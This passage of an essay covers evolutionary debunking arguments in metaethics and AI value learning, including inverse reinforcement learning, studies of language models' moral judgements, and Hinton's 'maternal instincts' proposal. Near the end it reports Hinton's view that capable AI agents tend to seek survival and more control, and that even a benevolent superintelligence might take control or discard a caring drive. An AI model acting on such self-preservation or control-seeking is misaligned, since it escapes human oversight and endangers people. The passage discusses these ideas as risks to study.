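A realist may say that natural selection favoured people who could recognise what they had reason to do. Street thinks it is simpler to suppose that ancestors who judged that they should care for their children tended to do so, and therefore had more surviving children, whether or not the judgement was true. Such a judgement works rather like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. It is also much harder to see how perceiving an independent moral truth would have kept anyone alive than to see how noticing a predator would.

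Street's explanation also covers the villagers, because treating outsiders worse would have directed help towards relatives and people likely to return it. A realist who thinks outsiders deserve equal treatment cannot say that this tendency evolved because it was correct. The realist could compare it to an optical illusion, which doesn't show that eyesight is unreliable in general. However, we have a good explanation of why accurate eyesight helped our ancestors but lack one for accurate moral perception.

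Realists often appeal to physical pain, which seems bad whatever anyone thinks about it. Street replies with a second dilemma. If pain is only a certain sensation, people could in principle enjoy it. If a drug made a patient enjoy the feeling of a broken leg, the patient would still have reasons to let the leg heal, but it would seem odd to insist that the feeling itself was bad. If a sensation counts as pain only when the person dislikes it, its badness depends on the person's attitude. Some realists would accept this, because they meant only that value is independent of people's beliefs and judgements, not of how things feel to them. This is reasonable, but it gives up some of the independence that Street was attacking.

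Others identify moral truths with ordinary facts that people could have learned. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Copp thinks moral truths depend on which rules would allow a society to meet its basic needs, including stable cooperation and peaceful relations with other societies. Because humans evolved to live in groups, their moral beliefs should fit such truths fairly well, and experience could correct beliefs that lead to war. Copp could therefore approve of the mother and criticise her neighbours. Street replies that Copp finds this theory plausible because of his own moral intuitions, which evolution has also influenced, so it would be no surprise if the theory agreed with them.

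### Joyce's version

Richard Joyce uses a similar argument to conclude that our moral beliefs are unjustified. Street, by contrast, assumes that many of our evaluative judgements are true and concludes that realism must be false.

Harvard University's *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022), a lecture handout on Joyce, begins with how helping relatives could have evolved. According to Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours helping when

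r × B > C,

where r is how closely the two individuals are related, B is the benefit to the one who receives help and C is the cost to the one who gives it. Benefits and costs here are gains and losses in reproduction. A parent and child have an r of 1/2, so helping a child can pay off if the benefit is more than twice the cost. First cousins have an r of 1/8, so the benefit has to be more than eight times the cost. Helping people outside the family could have evolved later, among individuals who returned favours and were hostile to those who took without giving.

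Joyce thinks a desire to help would not have been reliable enough, because tiredness or other desires can overcome it. An exhausted father may get up for a crying baby even though he doesn't want to, because he believes he has to. Joyce therefore suggests that natural selection gave people a tendency to believe in moral requirements that apply regardless of what they want.

Being useful does not by itself make moral beliefs unjustified, since simple arithmetic was useful too. Someone who saw three wolves enter a wood and two leave was safer for believing that one was still there, but only because one was. Joyce needs the further premise that moral beliefs would have been useful even if they were false. If so, people would have come to hold them either way. He compares them to the belief of John, who is paranoid about Sally and would think she was out to get him whatever she did. John's belief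 could be true, but he has no good reason to hold it.

Sinclair discusses another example in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*. You discover that someone once slipped you a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. The discovery doesn't show that Napoleon won, but you should doubt your belief until you have checked it, for example in a history book. With moral beliefs, however, we seem to have nothing to check them against except other moral beliefs.

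Sinclair argues that Joyce's conclusion does not follow. Suppose Jones tortured someone, and the victim's agony leads you to judge that he did wrong. We could explain your judgement by your evolved moral capacity and the victim's agony, without mentioning any moral truth. But if the act is wrong because it caused agony, your judgement still responds to what makes it wrong. Had there been no agony, you wouldn't have condemned Jones. Sinclair admits that this reply is somewhat unsettling, since it assumes that torture is wrong. He thinks the assumption is fair because Joyce has to show that moral beliefs could not be connected with moral truth in this way.

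*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* also questions the evolutionary hypotheses behind Street's and Joyce's arguments. If Prinz is right that people build morality out of general learning and ordinary emotions, Joyce is wrong that people have an inborn tendency to believe in moral requirements. This would harm Street's argument less, because it requires only that evolved tendencies have strongly influenced what people value. Street also says that any good scientific explanation of our values would cause trouble for realism if it left out moral truth, so a cultural explanation might serve her purpose equally well.

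### A third factor

Two things can be correlated because of a third factor, as when hot weather raises both ice cream sales and drownings. *The Epistemological Challenge to Metanormative Realism* (Enoch, 2010) uses this kind of explanation to defend realism. Enoch accepts that moral truths do not cause our beliefs and that our beliefs do not create moral truths, but he thinks survival may connect them.

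Philosophical Disquisitions (2010), a philosophy blog, describes an argument based on the assumption that survival and reproduction are usually good, at least for creatures like us, perhaps because they make other good things possible. If so, natural selection will tend to produce beliefs that favour something good, because it favours beliefs and desires that promote survival and reproduction. Many of those beliefs will then be true, even if nobody has perceived a moral truth.

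Enoch does not need our moral beliefs to match the moral truths closely. Realists accept that people make many moral mistakes, some of which they can correct by removing inconsistencies and drawing analogies. Enoch also accepts that his explanation leaves it a coincidence that the things natural selection favours are good. But he thinks one coincidence is better than a separate one for every true moral belief, and that our ability to do mathematics may involve similar luck.

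The mother fits this explanation well, because her care helps her son survive. But hostility to strangers may also have helped our ancestors survive, at the strangers' expense. To conclude that the villagers are wrong, Enoch has to count the survival of the family from downstream as good too. That is surely right, but it is a moral judgement, and the explanation does not show why natural selection would have led anyone to accept it.

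Critics make the same complaint about Enoch's starting point. They say that if evolution gives us reason to doubt our moral intuitions, he can't rely on the intuition that survival is good, because that intuition is one of those in doubt. Enoch's defenders can reply that nobody can show that eyesight is reliable without using the senses at some point, and that if we had to defend our moral beliefs without relying on any of them, we would fail whether or not humans had evolved.

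Darwin imagined people who had evolved to live like hive bees and thought it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. One of them could copy Enoch's argument by assuming that the strength of the hive is good and pointing out that natural selection favoured beliefs that strengthened it. That person would conclude, as confidently as we do, that their moral beliefs were mostly true. Enoch shows that realism is compatible with evolution, and someone who already has good reason to trust some moral beliefs can continue to do so. But his argument doesn't give us a reason to trust our moral beliefs rather than those of Darwin's imagined people.

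FitzPatrick thinks realists should not accept so much evolutionary influence on moral beliefs. People who condemn human trafficking can give reasons why it is wrong, such as the suffering it causes its victims and the violation of their rights. If trafficking really is wrong for these reasons, people may believe it is wrong because they have understood them. It's also hard to see how natural selection could explain why some people believe they should have no children, or give up most of what they own to help distant strangers. Street doubts that an ability to grasp moral truths could have arisen by accident, any more than an eye could. FitzPatrick replies that it may come from general reasoning, which also lets people do philosophy and quantum physics.

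FitzPatrick is right that Street cannot simply assume that all moral reasoning is the product of evolved bias, but FitzPatrick cannot assume that moral reasoning discovers independent truths either. On his view, a realist could say that her son's need gives the mother a good reason for what she does, while only an evolved bias explains the villagers' hostility. This natural reply relies on a moral judgement about what counts as a good reason.

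Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that even if realism were true and we knew many independent moral truths, we might know as a matter of fact that we ought to do something and still have to decide whether to do it. He calls this a "new open question".

### Value that begins with valuing

Street avoids her own dilemma by rejecting evaluative truths that are independent of our attitudes. In the 2006 paper she sketches a form of constructivism, which she has defended in other work. On this view, a person has a reason to do something if the judgement that they have it would survive in reflective equilibrium, the state they would reach by revising their judgements until these fit with one another and with the facts. Nothing was valuable until living creatures began to value things, and what is valuable depends on attitudes like theirs.

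The evolved starting point therefore matters on this view in a way that it doesn't for a realist. Suppose we learn that the mother loves her son because natural selection favoured parents who loved their children. A realist has to worry that natural selection might have led her away from the truth about what she has reason to do. Street doesn't face this worry, because she thinks there is no such truth independent of the mother's attitudes. The mother's love helps determine what she has reason to do, and it will almost certainly survive reflection.

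Even so, the mother's love has authority because it is hers and fits with the rest of what she values, not because it evolved. An attitude she learned from her grandmother or took from a novel would count in the same way. An evolved attitude can also fail this test. If one of the villagers would give up his hostility after thinking it through, he is mistaken now, even if he feels no doubt.

But another villager might think it through and still turn away the family from downstream, because he values loyalty to his village above everything else. If he has no false beliefs about the family and is perfectly consistent, then on Street's view he makes no mistake about his own reasons. The rest of us may have excellent reasons to stop him, but we can't say that he has overlooked a truth that would hold whatever he valued. A realist can say this, but then has to explain how we know that truth.

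### Distrusting some intuitions

Joshua Greene and Peter Singer use evolution and psychology to argue against some moral intuitions while keeping others. Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, studied how people react to imaginary cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people think it is permissible to flip a switch that sends the trolley onto another track, where it will kill one person. But if the only way to save the five is to push a very large man off a bridge into the trolley's path, most people think doing so is wrong.

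The bridge case produces more activity in brain areas associated with emotion, and the switch case produces more in areas associated with deliberate thought. Greene suggests that people evolved a strong aversion to attacking others at close range because violence within a group threatened cooperation. He thinks philosophers who defend strict rules against using a person in this way are often rationalising that aversion. In his view, careful reasoning supports doing whatever has the best results overall.

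The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we would also expect strong emotion if pushing the man violated his rights. We can test Greene's explanation with a case in which a lever drops the man off the bridge, so nobody has to touch him. If people still object, aversion to hands-on violence can't be the whole explanation. Even if it were, we would still have to ask whether the way someone causes a death ever matters morally, and we can't answer that with a brain scan.

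Singer and the philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek defend the principle that everyone's good matters equally. They argue that evolution explains away our tendency to favour ourselves, our families and our groups, while the principle of equal concern comes from reason. This would count against the villagers, but also against the belief that the mother has a special duty to her son. Singer could still approve of what she did, because children generally do better when their parents put them first. That would justify parental care by its results, regardless of how it evolved.

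FitzPatrick answers with an evolutionary explanation of equal concern. Early humans may have lived in groups so small that there was little chance of wasting help on outsiders. Natural selection could then have produced a fairly indiscriminate sympathy, which some people now extend to the whole world. Singer and de Lazari-Radek might say that people have since found good reasons for equal concern, whatever its origin, but someone who believes in special duties to children can say the same about those duties.

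An evolutionary explanation is more useful when we already have some reason to doubt a belief. Suppose a man condemns homosexuality but cannot say whom it harms or what else is wrong with it, and experiments suggest that such judgements often come from disgust. The explanation then accounts for why he would hold the belief even if nothing supported it. Something similar may be true of the villagers if they call the family dirty or dishonest without knowing anything about them. Natural selection explains the mother's behaviour just as well, but we have no comparable reason to think she is mistaken.

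### Whether reflection is enough

We therefore need a standard for keeping the care and rejecting the hostility, and so far every standard has depended on other values. Perhaps people can find one by reflecting on what they already care about. If asked why her son deserved to be rescued, the mother might say that he was frightened and would have drowned. The children from downstream are frightened too, and may not survive the winter without shelter. If fear and danger were reasons to help her son, they seem to be reasons to help those children, though perhaps weaker ones for her. Hostility also often depends on beliefs that people can check, such as the belief that strangers carry disease or will steal.

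Street warns, as part of an argument against realism, that people can judge their values only by relying on other values they hold. If evolution distorted most of their values, people who reflect would be using distorted values to judge the others. The Humanist's *Does Evolution Undercut Moral Knowledge?* raises a similar worry about group loyalty. Someone biased towards their own group may become more consistently biased by reflecting. The mother, for example, could say that she rescued her son simply because he was hers, and conclude that she owes nothing to other people's children.

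This problem is more serious for a realist than for Street, because only the realist needs reflection to reach a truth that doesn't depend on where people start. But people start with sympathy for those who suffer and a dislike of arbitrary treatment as well as with bias, and they can use these to criticise their loyalties. The abolition of the Atlantic slave trade suggests that large numbers of people can come to extend moral concern to those their society had excluded. A realist will call this the discovery of a truth, while a constructivist can say that opponents of slavery worked out what their own values required, or persuaded others to change theirs.

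The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Allen Buchanan and Rachell Powell's view that evolution prepared people for both kinds of response. On their account, signs of threat from another group, such as competition or disease, bring out tribal attitudes, and people become more inclusive when those signs are rare. Politicians can bring out the same hostility by persuading people that they are in danger. If they are right, the villagers might reach different conclusions after a good harvest and after a flood, even if they reflected equally carefully both times.

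We might say that the villagers should trust the conclusion they would reach when they feel safe, because frightened people exaggerate danger. That is a good reason if the danger is imaginary. But a hostile villager could reply that safe people forget what hunger is like, and he might be right that there is too little food for everyone. The villagers would then have to decide how much of their own children's food to give to someone else's children. They could think about this carefully and still disagree, and learning how their feelings evolved would not settle which of them was right.

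## Whether knowing the brain helps a machine infer human values

Facts about the evolved brain might help a machine find out what people value, even if a value gains no authority from having evolved. This is the most practical part of Sarma and Hay's proposal, which builds on three principles from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A machine should have no purpose except to realise human values, start out uncertain what those values are, and learn about them from people's choices.

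A machine that infers human values needs a first guess, or prior, about what they are. Sarma and Hay would base this prior on what mammals have in common. They say a good prior would help the machine learn from fewer examples and make fewer mistakes, and might make some calculations practical that would otherwise take too long.

### Inferring wants from behaviour

A chess program can learn by reinforcement because anyone can write down the reward function, which is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It is much harder to write one for scrambling an egg. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, lets a machine work out the reward function by watching people do the task. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual assumption, which is that people act so as to make

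r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …

as large as they can on average. Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on, while β is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A machine that only copies what people do would be little use in a new situation. Economists, who independently developed much the same method as inverse reinforcement learning, faced this problem in Denmark. The country has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past sales could not show what a lower tax would do. Researchers used the way drivers owned and traded cars under the existing tax to infer their preferences, then calculated what they would do under other taxes. Rawat and Rust think the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning is in Google Maps, where the method inferred from 110 million trips how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. This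 improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

Sarma and Hay hope that machines could do something similar for human conflicts. In their example, one friend wants an Indian restaurant and the other an Italian one. If the first really wants spicy food and the second wants noodles, a Thai restaurant would suit them both.

The difficulty, as with the parent who gets up at night, is that several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, which is why the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed. Suppose the parent is a father who wants either his baby's comfort or only some quiet. To see how much a first guess would help a machine decide between the two, we can write Bayes' rule in odds form:

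new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The odds are the probability of the first hypothesis divided by the probability of the second. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Visits to a crying baby have a ratio of 1 and leave the odds unchanged. But suppose the father also looks in when the baby is silent, and is twice as likely to do this if he cares about its comfort. Each such visit doubles the odds, and after n of them

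new odds = starting odds × 2ⁿ.

To be 99% sure, the machine needs odds of at least 99 to 1. If the father cares about the baby's comfort, the number of visits needed to reach those odds depends on the machine's starting guess.

| Starting probability of the true hypothesis | Starting odds | Visits needed | Final odds | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 7 | 128 to 1 | 99.2% |
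| 90% | 9 to 1 | 4 | 144 to 1 | 99.3% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 10 | about 114 to 1 | 99.1% |

A good guess therefore saves three visits, and an equally bad one adds three. Real evidence is less consistent, because some nights would be misleading, but Sarma and Hay are right about the principle.

A good initial guess saves only a fixed number of observations, however, so it matters less as data become plentiful. Even a true hypothesis that starts with a probability of one in a million needs only 27 visits. A good guess is most useful when examples are scarce or when a single mistake would be serious, such as a household robot cooking the family pet. The worst guess is a probability of zero, because no amount of evidence can raise it. If engineers treated Panksepp's seven systems as a complete list and ruled out every other value, their machine could never learn that people care about avoiding what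 disgusts them.

A mammalian starting point would also have to favour the right hypothesis. It would help to exclude strange ones, such as that the father gets up because he wants to take a prime number of steps each night. But it may not help much in choosing between the two serious candidates, that he wants the baby to be comfortable and that he wants the noise to stop. CARE would explain the first, and the second would fit mammals' tendency to get away from unpleasant noises.

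### Separating what people want from how badly they plan

The calculation assumed that the machine knew how likely the father was to look in on the baby, given what he wanted. Researchers commonly assume that people are "noisily rational", meaning that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value to the person. On this assumption, people mostly choose well, and their mistakes are random, so the mistakes tend to cancel out over many observations.

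But many human mistakes are systematic. Suppose a man smokes every evening although he sincerely wants to stop, and a machine treats each cigarette as 2-to-1 evidence that he is happy to smoke rather than wanting to stop. If it starts with a 90% probability that he wants to stop, then after four cigarettes it will rate it more likely that he is happy to smoke. The machine goes wrong, despite a good starting guess about his values, because its model of how those values lead to his behaviour is wrong.

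Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that watching people cannot solve this problem by itself. They divide a person into a reward function R, which contains what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. If π is the person's behaviour in every possible situation, then

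π = p(R).

Even if the machine already knows a person's policy π, and so can predict everything the person will ever do, it still cannot work out their reward function R, because for any reward function, some planner would turn it into the same behaviour.

Some of the resulting explanations are absurd, even though they predict the father's behaviour perfectly. He might be fully rational and want only to perform the actions he performs. He might want most of all to avoid those actions, but be so irrational that he always picks the worst option. Or he might want nothing at all and act mechanically.

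Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate it, and find that preferring the simplest doesn't help here. Once we have a program that predicts what the father does, it takes only a few more lines to add that he wants to do exactly that. A sensible explanation also has to specify which of his actions are mistakes, and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation of their behavior would have to include why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

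The claim that sensible explanations are more complex is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. But preferring simple explanations also fails for a reason that doesn't depend on the conjecture. Any sensible explanation has a counterpart in which the person wants the opposite of everything and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever it is given. The counterpart is about as simple and predicts the same behaviour. A father who loves his baby and looks after it imperfectly is then indistinguishable from one who hates his baby but is so bad at hurting it that he mostly looks after it instead.

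The consequences could be serious if a machine acted on what it inferred. If the machine cannot rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, the result will be at least half as bad as the worst possible failure under at least one candidate function.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we rely on assumptions we did not get from behaviour alone when we reject the idea that most fathers secretly hate their babies. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which wants are likely and what counts as reasonably rational behaviour, and they compare the problem to Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". People share enough of these assumptions to understand one another, but not all of them. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

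Inverse reinforcement learning can still be useful despite this result. Google Maps can learn from drivers because most choose sensible routes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly how far behaviour can depart from each standard model before the machine draws faulty conclusions about rewards. They also say that no simple model is likely to capture fully how human preferences relate to human behaviour.

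### Looking inside the brain

Sarma and Hay propose using the mammalian brain as a guide to R, the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests that a guide to p, the planner, would be more valuable. Knowledge of the brain might provide that too, since their theorem is about machines that observe only behaviour.

They discuss this possibility themselves with an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand and can either call Bob's bet or fold. She may want to win money, or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. If she calls because she wants money, she must think that she has the better cards. If she calls because she wants to flatter Bob, she must have decided from his confident manner that he holds the one hand that could beat hers. Her choice fits both explanations. But if we could read the program in her head, we might find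 that it estimates the strength of the cards and calls when she will probably win, or that it analyses Bob's behaviour and calls when she will probably lose.

Reading a person's preferences from their brain works only if we know what the parts of the brain's program represent. Nerve cells don't come with labels such as "chance of winning", as lines of computer code sometimes do. Byrnes asked how genes could attach an instinct to a concept when they cannot specify where in the brain that concept will be. Researchers face a similar problem, since they have to find the concepts and work out what they mean.

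A machine could also assume that people's apparent mistakes would have made sense in the conditions in which humans evolved, and use knowledge of those conditions to infer how people plan. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this is extremely difficult in practice, and that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not. For example, the smoker may not want children, even though natural selection favored having them.

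Brain research can still make some of the absurd explanations much less believable. If a signal in the father's brain makes him more likely to repeat whatever he did just before it, it would be odd to conclude that the signal marks what he most wants to avoid. To go further, we would have to decide that this signal is the one that shows what he values, but the brain has more than one signal of this kind, and they can conflict.

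### "Wanting" and "liking"

In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine produced pleasure. Kent Berridge was one of them until his taste experiments gave results he didn't expect. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, explain that he measured pleasure by facial expressions. Human babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and apes, monkeys and rats react similarly.

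Drugs that block dopamine did not change rats' reactions to sweetness. Researchers then destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' striatum, a region deep in the brain that includes the nucleus accumbens. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they still showed the usual signs of enjoyment when a sweet solution was put into their mouths. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste. Stimulating the dopamine system in other rats made them pursue and eat more food, but they did not appear to enjoy it more.

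Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson concluded that dopamine produces "wanting" and not "liking". They put "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish it from ordinary wanting, which *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* describes as a desire for a goal that a person can state. "Wanting" is a pull towards something, and cues linked to a reward, such as the smell of a bakery, can trigger it.

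Studies of people support the distinction between wanting and liking. Suppressing dopamine reduces how much people want rewards but not how much they like them. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, can be apathetic about food and still give milkshakes normal ratings for pleasantness. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both were worthless and insisted they had sampled the two equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. They may have "wanted" the drug without consciously desiring or enjoying it.

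Robinson and Berridge use the separation of "wanting" and "liking" to explain addiction. Repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems more sensitive to the drug and anything associated with it. The change can last for months or years after they stop, so a familiar street corner may set off a powerful urge long after withdrawal has ended. Other researchers put more weight on the distress of withdrawal, on habit or on poor self-control, and some still think addiction involves too little dopamine activity. These disputes are mainly about what causes addiction, and Robinson and Berridge's account could be incomplete even if "wanting" and "liking" are separate.

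Suppose a machine has complete access to the brain of a man who has used cocaine for years. His dopamine system reacts more strongly to cocaine than to anything else, so by that measure he values the drug above his family and his job. His pleasure in it has faded, so by that measure he values it less than a good meal. When he thinks about his life, he sincerely wants to quit, so in his considered judgement the drug has no value or negative value.

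Even with all this information, the machine could still be unable to determine which measure to use. If it treats the dopamine signal as his reward function, he is planning well, because he is ingenious at getting the drug. If it uses his considered judgement instead, the signal is a fault in his planning that keeps him from what he wants. These are two of Armstrong and Mindermann's explanations, and both fit the facts about his brain as well as his behaviour.

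Most of us would side with his considered judgement. Watson's distinction between wanting and valuing gives a reason, since the man feels driven to take the drug but sees nothing good in it. But considered judgement isn't always the best guide. Someone raised to be ashamed of dancing may sincerely condemn it yet take great pleasure in it, and we might then trust the pleasure more. Knowing the brain helps a machine detect that the three measures differ, so it can avoid concluding from a thousand doses that the man loves cocaine. Somebody still has to decide which measure should count.

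### Sotala's definition

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016), Kaj Sotala, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a definition of values based on what the brain has learned. Sotala thinks preferences, as economists define them, reveal too little about why people choose as they do. In one test, children point to either a tray of five treats or a tray of two, and receive the other tray. Three-year-olds often point to the five treats even though they understand the rule. A machine that inferred their preferences from their choices would conclude that they want fewer treats.

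Preferences also don't show how to apply a value in new circumstances. Under American law, landowners once controlled the air above their land with no upper limit. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. To judge whether the change was reasonable, a machine would have to know why people cared about owning land.

Sotala's alternative distinguishes reward from value. In reinforcement learning, the value of a situation is the total reward an agent can expect from it, with later rewards counting for less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, a reward of 10 that is three steps away gives the present situation a value of 0.9³ × 10, or about 7.3, even though the situation itself contains no reward. Sotala suggests that people form concepts that group situations in which they have received rewards, and that these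 concepts then come to feel pleasant or unpleasant. Sotala defines human values as concepts that people have come to care about for their own sake in this way. The sources of reward include food and pain, but also emotions, moral intuitions and the customs of a culture.

This fits well with Byrnes's view that people learn values from inborn rewards. It would also give engineers a method in which a machine first identifies what a person finds rewarding, then maps their concepts and the feelings attached to them, and uses the map to predict how they would judge a new situation. The machine would also predict how the person would judge its own plans, so it could not rewrite someone's brain to make them easier to please unless they would approve by their present values.

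Sotala knows that "wanting" and "liking" can separate, and mostly uses "liking" because what people enjoy seems closer to what matters to them than what they feel compelled to seek. Sotala calls this a preliminary conjecture. It is also the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say we need, since no experiment on rats could show that enjoyment matters more than craving.

The assumption gives a reasonable answer for the man who no longer enjoys cocaine, but it does less well with people addicted to alcohol who still enjoy drinking. Sotala could say that the idea of being a drinker has become unpleasant to them, or that the idea of giving up has become attractive. But then they like both drinking and the thought of stopping, and the definition doesn't determine which should prevail. Sotala admits that the framework doesn't fully explain why people act against their wish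 to change.

### What language models learn from text

Sarma and Hay wrote before language models could describe human values in any detail. These models now learn a great deal from books, conversations and websites about what people approve of, without starting from a theory of the mammalian brain. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research that identified broad moral categories in the internal activity of such models, which suggests they can form these categories without explicit moral training.

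Language models' verdicts often match those of people. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 gave the same answer as the majority of human annotators 88 to 89% of the time. The annotators agreed with one another about 88% of the time, although agreeing with a majority is generally easier than agreeing with another individual.

Larger models tend to do better. Several studies use the Moral Machine, a project that asked people in about 230 countries and territories whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 75 versions and configurations of models and found that the distance D between a model's preferences and people's fell with its size S roughly as

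D ∝ S^(−0.10).

A model ten times as large would therefore be about 21% closer to human judgements. Size accounted for only half of the variation, and newer models are not always closer. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, a version of GPT-4 from January 2024 came closer to human judgements than most of the later GPT-4o and o1 models.

Matching the average human verdict is easier than matching the range of human opinion. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models tend to be nearly certain about Moral Machine dilemmas on which people are divided, and their judgements change with the language of the question. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a test of two older models on 60 situations that 940 people had rated. The models' ratings rose and fell with the human ones but differed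 clearly from them in 52 situations. One model used only 9 different scores and the other 16, while the human averages took 57 different values.

Models also do worse on difficult or unfamiliar cases. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that they agree closely with people on everyday dilemmas when people largely agree with each other. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) tested judgements that depend on the circumstances of an action. Models working alone matched the majority in only about 30% of scenarios, and a method that also learned from human judgements raised this to about 60%. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' judgements about who is to blame change when researchers present the same dilemma differently, without adding any morally relevant facts.

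A model may also agree with people about an action but misjudge the motives they see behind it. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compares how people and five models responded to a story about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either reports it or stays silent. Both people and models thought better of the doctor who reported it. But people did not think this doctor was any keener to help others, and they were more inclined to suspect a wish to harm a colleague. All five models judged this doctor to be keener to help, and they were not consistently more inclined to suspect a wish to harm. Telling the models to answer as people of particular ages and backgrounds made little difference.

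*Agreement Is Not Alignment* found something similar when it compared the moral principles that people and models chose to explain their answers. It measured overlap by dividing the number of principles two answers shared by the number that appeared in either. The average overlap was 0.69 among the leading models and 0.35 between people and models. It was only 0.42 among people, so people also often reach the same verdict for different reasons.

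Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations of models' ethical competence and found that most checked only whether models matched human judgements on carefully chosen cases. The good results may therefore overstate how well models would predict judgements in ordinary life. Even a model that predicts them well may not act on the values it can describe.

Even so, text probably now provides most of what Sarma and Hay wanted from a mammalian starting point. A model trained on millions of accounts of family life would already assign a high probability to the father caring about his baby. Its training text would also cover boarding schools, funerals and runaway slaves, which Panksepp's systems leave out. In many ordinary cases, its starting probability would be well above the 90% in the worked example, so a theory of the mammalian brain could save it only a few observations.

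Text also supplies some of the assumptions that behaviour alone cannot. People constantly write explanations of one another's mistakes, saying that a friend was drunk and didn't mean it, or that an addict is not really choosing. A model can learn to predict such explanations. But Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that we still have to decide whether to accept them, because writing is itself behaviour, and people in different places explain the same act differently.

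More knowledge of shared emotional systems would not obviously correct the models' present failures either. The models have trouble with disagreement, context and mixed motives, and all people share the seven systems, including those who disagree. Better information about rivalry might have led the models to treat the doctor as more suspect. But Panksepp left social dominance off his list, and engineers could teach this more directly by showing the models how people had judged similar cases.

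Brain research would help more where people cannot describe what they want, or describe it wrongly. The cocaine users misreported their choices, so a machine that relied on their words would have missed what they were doing. A newborn can't speak, but its face shows whether it likes a taste, and we can read that expression with more confidence because other mammals make it too.

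## Whether an AI with built-in caring drives would serve people

A machine that can predict when a father will get up for his crying baby may not care whether the baby is all right. To serve people, it also needs a motive to act on what it knows. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, thinks this motive should resemble a mother's.

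### Hinton's "maternal instincts"

Hinton made the proposal at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’* that Hinton expects any smart AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, whatever task people give it. He argues that people can't expect to dominate something more intelligent than themselves, so he looked for a case in which the less intelligent party has control. The only one he knows is "a mother being controlled by her baby".

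He also argued that the instinct might last because most AI mothers would not want us to die, and so would not want to get rid of it. This reasoning is sound, though limited. If someone offered a mother a pill that would end her love for her son, she would refuse it, since she could foresee what would happen to him.

His later statements are less hopeful. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Hinton said present systems mainly pursue whatever goal people give them, not our well-being. He thought a really smart AI told to reduce carbon dioxide would realise that people wanted a better world to live in, and so would not get rid of them. But he said even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control, simply to get things done. In October, EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*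 reported that he questioned whether a protective drive could endure in a system able to change its own code. He still thinks developers have to try, and said "we're toast" if we don't make AI care about us.

The October doubt exposes an assumption in the August argument. An AI would protect its caring drive only if that drive already governed its decisions when it first became able to rewrite itself. If the drive were weak, the AI might follow some other goal when rewriting itself. If the drive were strong but slightly wrong, the AI would have the same reason to preserve the mistake.

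Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, wanted something simpler. According to illuminem, he replied that engineers should hard-wire guardrails such as "submission to humans" and "empathy", along with basic rules like not running people over. These can conflict too. If an old man falls and orders his care robot to leave him alone, the robot can't both obey him and stay to help, as empathy would require.

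Other critics object to the word "maternal". Futurism's *Mommy Issues* points out that many women feel no immediate bond with their babies, and that the bond often develops over time. The correction is fair, but it doesn't count against an inherited basis for care, since fathers and older siblings in some species appear to use the same brain region as mothers. It does suggest that engineers would have to reproduce a process of learning to care, not just a mechanism that turns care on.

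### Whether care needs a body

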